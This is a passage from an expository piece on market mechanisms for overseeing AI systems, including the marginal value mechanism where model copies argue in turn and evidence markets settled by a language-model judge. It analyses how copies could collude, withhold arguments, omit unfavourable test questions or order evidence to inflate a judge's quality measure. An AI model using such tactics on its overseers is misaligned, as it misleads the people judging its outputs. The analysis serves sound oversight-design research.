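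Under the recursive inspection protocol, before buying a fact, the buyer's model can request information from the market on whether that fact is misleading. Before buying that information, it can request advice on it, and so on to a fixed depth. The model decides on the deepest purchases first and keeps what it buys while deciding on the shallower ones.

Remembering the advice matters because advice about a purchase can also bear on the original decision. Suppose a buyer is choosing between raw beans, boiled beans and rice. The market offers the fact that beans are toxic, and then, as advice on whether to buy that fact, the information that boiling removes the toxins. The buyer can choose boiled beans, the best option, only if the model remembers this advice after using it. Otherwise the buyer will settle for rice.

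Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before seeing any offers, a buyer expects to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that uses only purchased information. The proof compares ways of buying from the same set of offers, so it does not cover how sellers choose what to offer, or whether a seller with several facts would sell them gradually.

### Market making beyond probabilities

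For training AI systems, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a second design, the marginal value mechanism, which generalises market making to any decision. Copies of one model speak in turn, all with the same knowledge. After each statement, the overseer notes what a human would now decide. Once nobody has anything worth adding, the human estimates how much each statement improved the decision, taking account of everything said. In symbols, copy n receives

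E[ U(x_n) − U(x_(n−1)) | all statements ] − (cost of statement n),

where x_n is the decision the human would have made after statement n, and U is its value. The decision could be which treatment to give or which design to build.

If the decision is to report a probability under the logarithmic score, and statements cost nothing, this mechanism is the LMSR settled on the human's final opinion, as in the last row of the earlier table. It therefore fixes the earlier defect of paying an arguer for its own reversals. It also rewards the first copy for including the missing context. If that copy states only the striking fact, it loses 0.047 and the second copy earns 0.092 by adding the context. If the first copy states both facts, it earns 0.044.

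Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh conclude that in equilibrium the first copy makes the most valuable statement that no later copy can profitably challenge, and the others add nothing. The information comes out at once because each copy speaks only once and is rewarded separately. Copies that cared about their joint reward would instead try to move the human's final opinion as far as possible from where it started. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore leave the number of copies open, so that another can always join and expose the others.

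Even without collusion, the best information can stay hidden. Suppose a human would choose option 0, but option 1 is better by one unit of value. A cheap argument supports option 1, and another cheap argument appears to refute it. A third argument would answer the refutation but costs 100 to produce. The first copy predicts that the refutation will be made and that nobody will pay to answer it, so it withholds the first argument. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that such losses can never exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but have not proved it.

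### Paying for evidence as well as beliefs

Evidence markets make disclosure pay directly. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, a trader may submit evidence, a probability or both. The payment is

β_new log(new) − β_old log(old),

which is the LMSR except that the stakes, here called β, fall as the total quality of the evidence rises. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so lower stakes improve the score. Suppose a trader leaves the probability at 0.5 and submits evidence that lowers β from 1 to 0.9. The score rises from −0.693 to −0.624, and the trader earns 0.069 whatever the answer is.

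The expected payment to a trader with belief q splits into two parts,

β_old D(q || old) + (β_old − β_new) H(q),

where D is relative entropy and H is entropy. The first part pays for improving the forecast. The second pays for evidence and is largest when the question is most uncertain. At a probability of 0.9, the same evidence would earn only 0.033 on average. The overseer's total loss is still limited, to the initial β times log n for n possible answers.

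Hossain and colleagues prove that, when the overseer will observe the outcome, a trader does best by reporting its true belief and submitting all its evidence. The result holds whatever other traders do, but it treats each trader's arrival separately and does not cover whether a trader would gain by coming back later.

### Settling on the evidence itself

If there will be no outcome to observe, the market can settle based on the evidence. Hossain and colleagues use the example of a market on which language model is better at some task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that answers correctly. Once traders have submitted K questions, a lottery picks the winning model. Model i wins with a probability proportional to e^(θ_i/τ), where θ_i is the share of questions it answered correctly and τ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the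 models' chances more equal.

A trader can now influence the result by leaving out questions that its favourite fails. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on this influence. If a trader holds |E| pieces of evidence and submits only some, its probabilities for the possible winners change by at most

|E| / (τK)

in total. From this they derive a limit on what the trader can gain by withholding, and the limit can be as small as the overseer likes if τ is high enough. They call the result approximate truthfulness.

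The table shows this calculation for a trader with 5 of 100 questions and an initial β of 1. One model answers 70 questions correctly and the other 50. The last column shows the most an honest trader could earn by moving the probability from 0.5.

| τ | Chance that the better model wins | Limit on the change in probabilities | Limit on the gain from withholding | Most that a better forecast can earn |
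|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.05 | 0.354 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.001 |

The guarantee is of little use at the lower temperatures, because the limit on gains from withholding exceeds anything the trader could earn from its forecast. This limit is a worst case, and the real gains may be much smaller. At a temperature of 10 the limit becomes useful. A trader whose questions lower β by 0.1 earns about 0.069 for them, so it cannot gain by withholding them all. But the lottery is then almost a coin toss, and its price gives the overseer very little information. Hossain and colleagues reply that the overseer can ignore the lottery and look at the collected test results, which are what it wanted.

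### What if the trader comes back?

A large enough payment for evidence can outweigh the gain from waiting. In the earlier question of whether two coins both landed heads, now with an observed outcome, suppose that proof of either coin lowers β from 1 by x. If Alice reveals her coin on her first turn, she expects 0.216 + 0.347x. If she waits until Bob has revealed his, she expects 0.347 × (1 − x), because his evidence has lowered the stakes and the answer is no longer uncertain when she submits hers. Alice does better by revealing first when x is above about 0.19, but with smaller payments for evidence she still prefers to wait.

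Evidence also makes bluffing harder. If Alice has tails, she cannot prove that she has heads, and Bob may distrust a report of 0.5 that comes without proof. This argument assumes that traders may withhold evidence but never fabricate it. Hossain and colleagues also assume that evidence costs nothing to obtain and that the overseer can measure its quality reliably.

Under the proposal, a language model judges the evidence. If the market settles based on the evidence, any trader can challenge the judge's decision by putting up money, which the trader loses if the judge upholds the decision. Traders cannot check the evidence themselves, because those who hold a position want the evidence to favour it, and those who plan to trade later want to keep the stakes high.

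For markets that settle on an observed outcome, Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of each new piece of evidence by the relative entropy between the judge's beliefs before and after reading it, and adding up the results. Hubinger's reward for questions with many answers uses the same measure, and this one can be exploited in the same way. Suppose a trader has two true pieces of evidence. The first alone would move the judge from 0.5 to 0.1, and both together would move it to 0.9. Submitting both together adds 0.368 to the measured quality, but submitting the first and then the second adds 2.126, so the trader would have a reason to present the misleading piece first.
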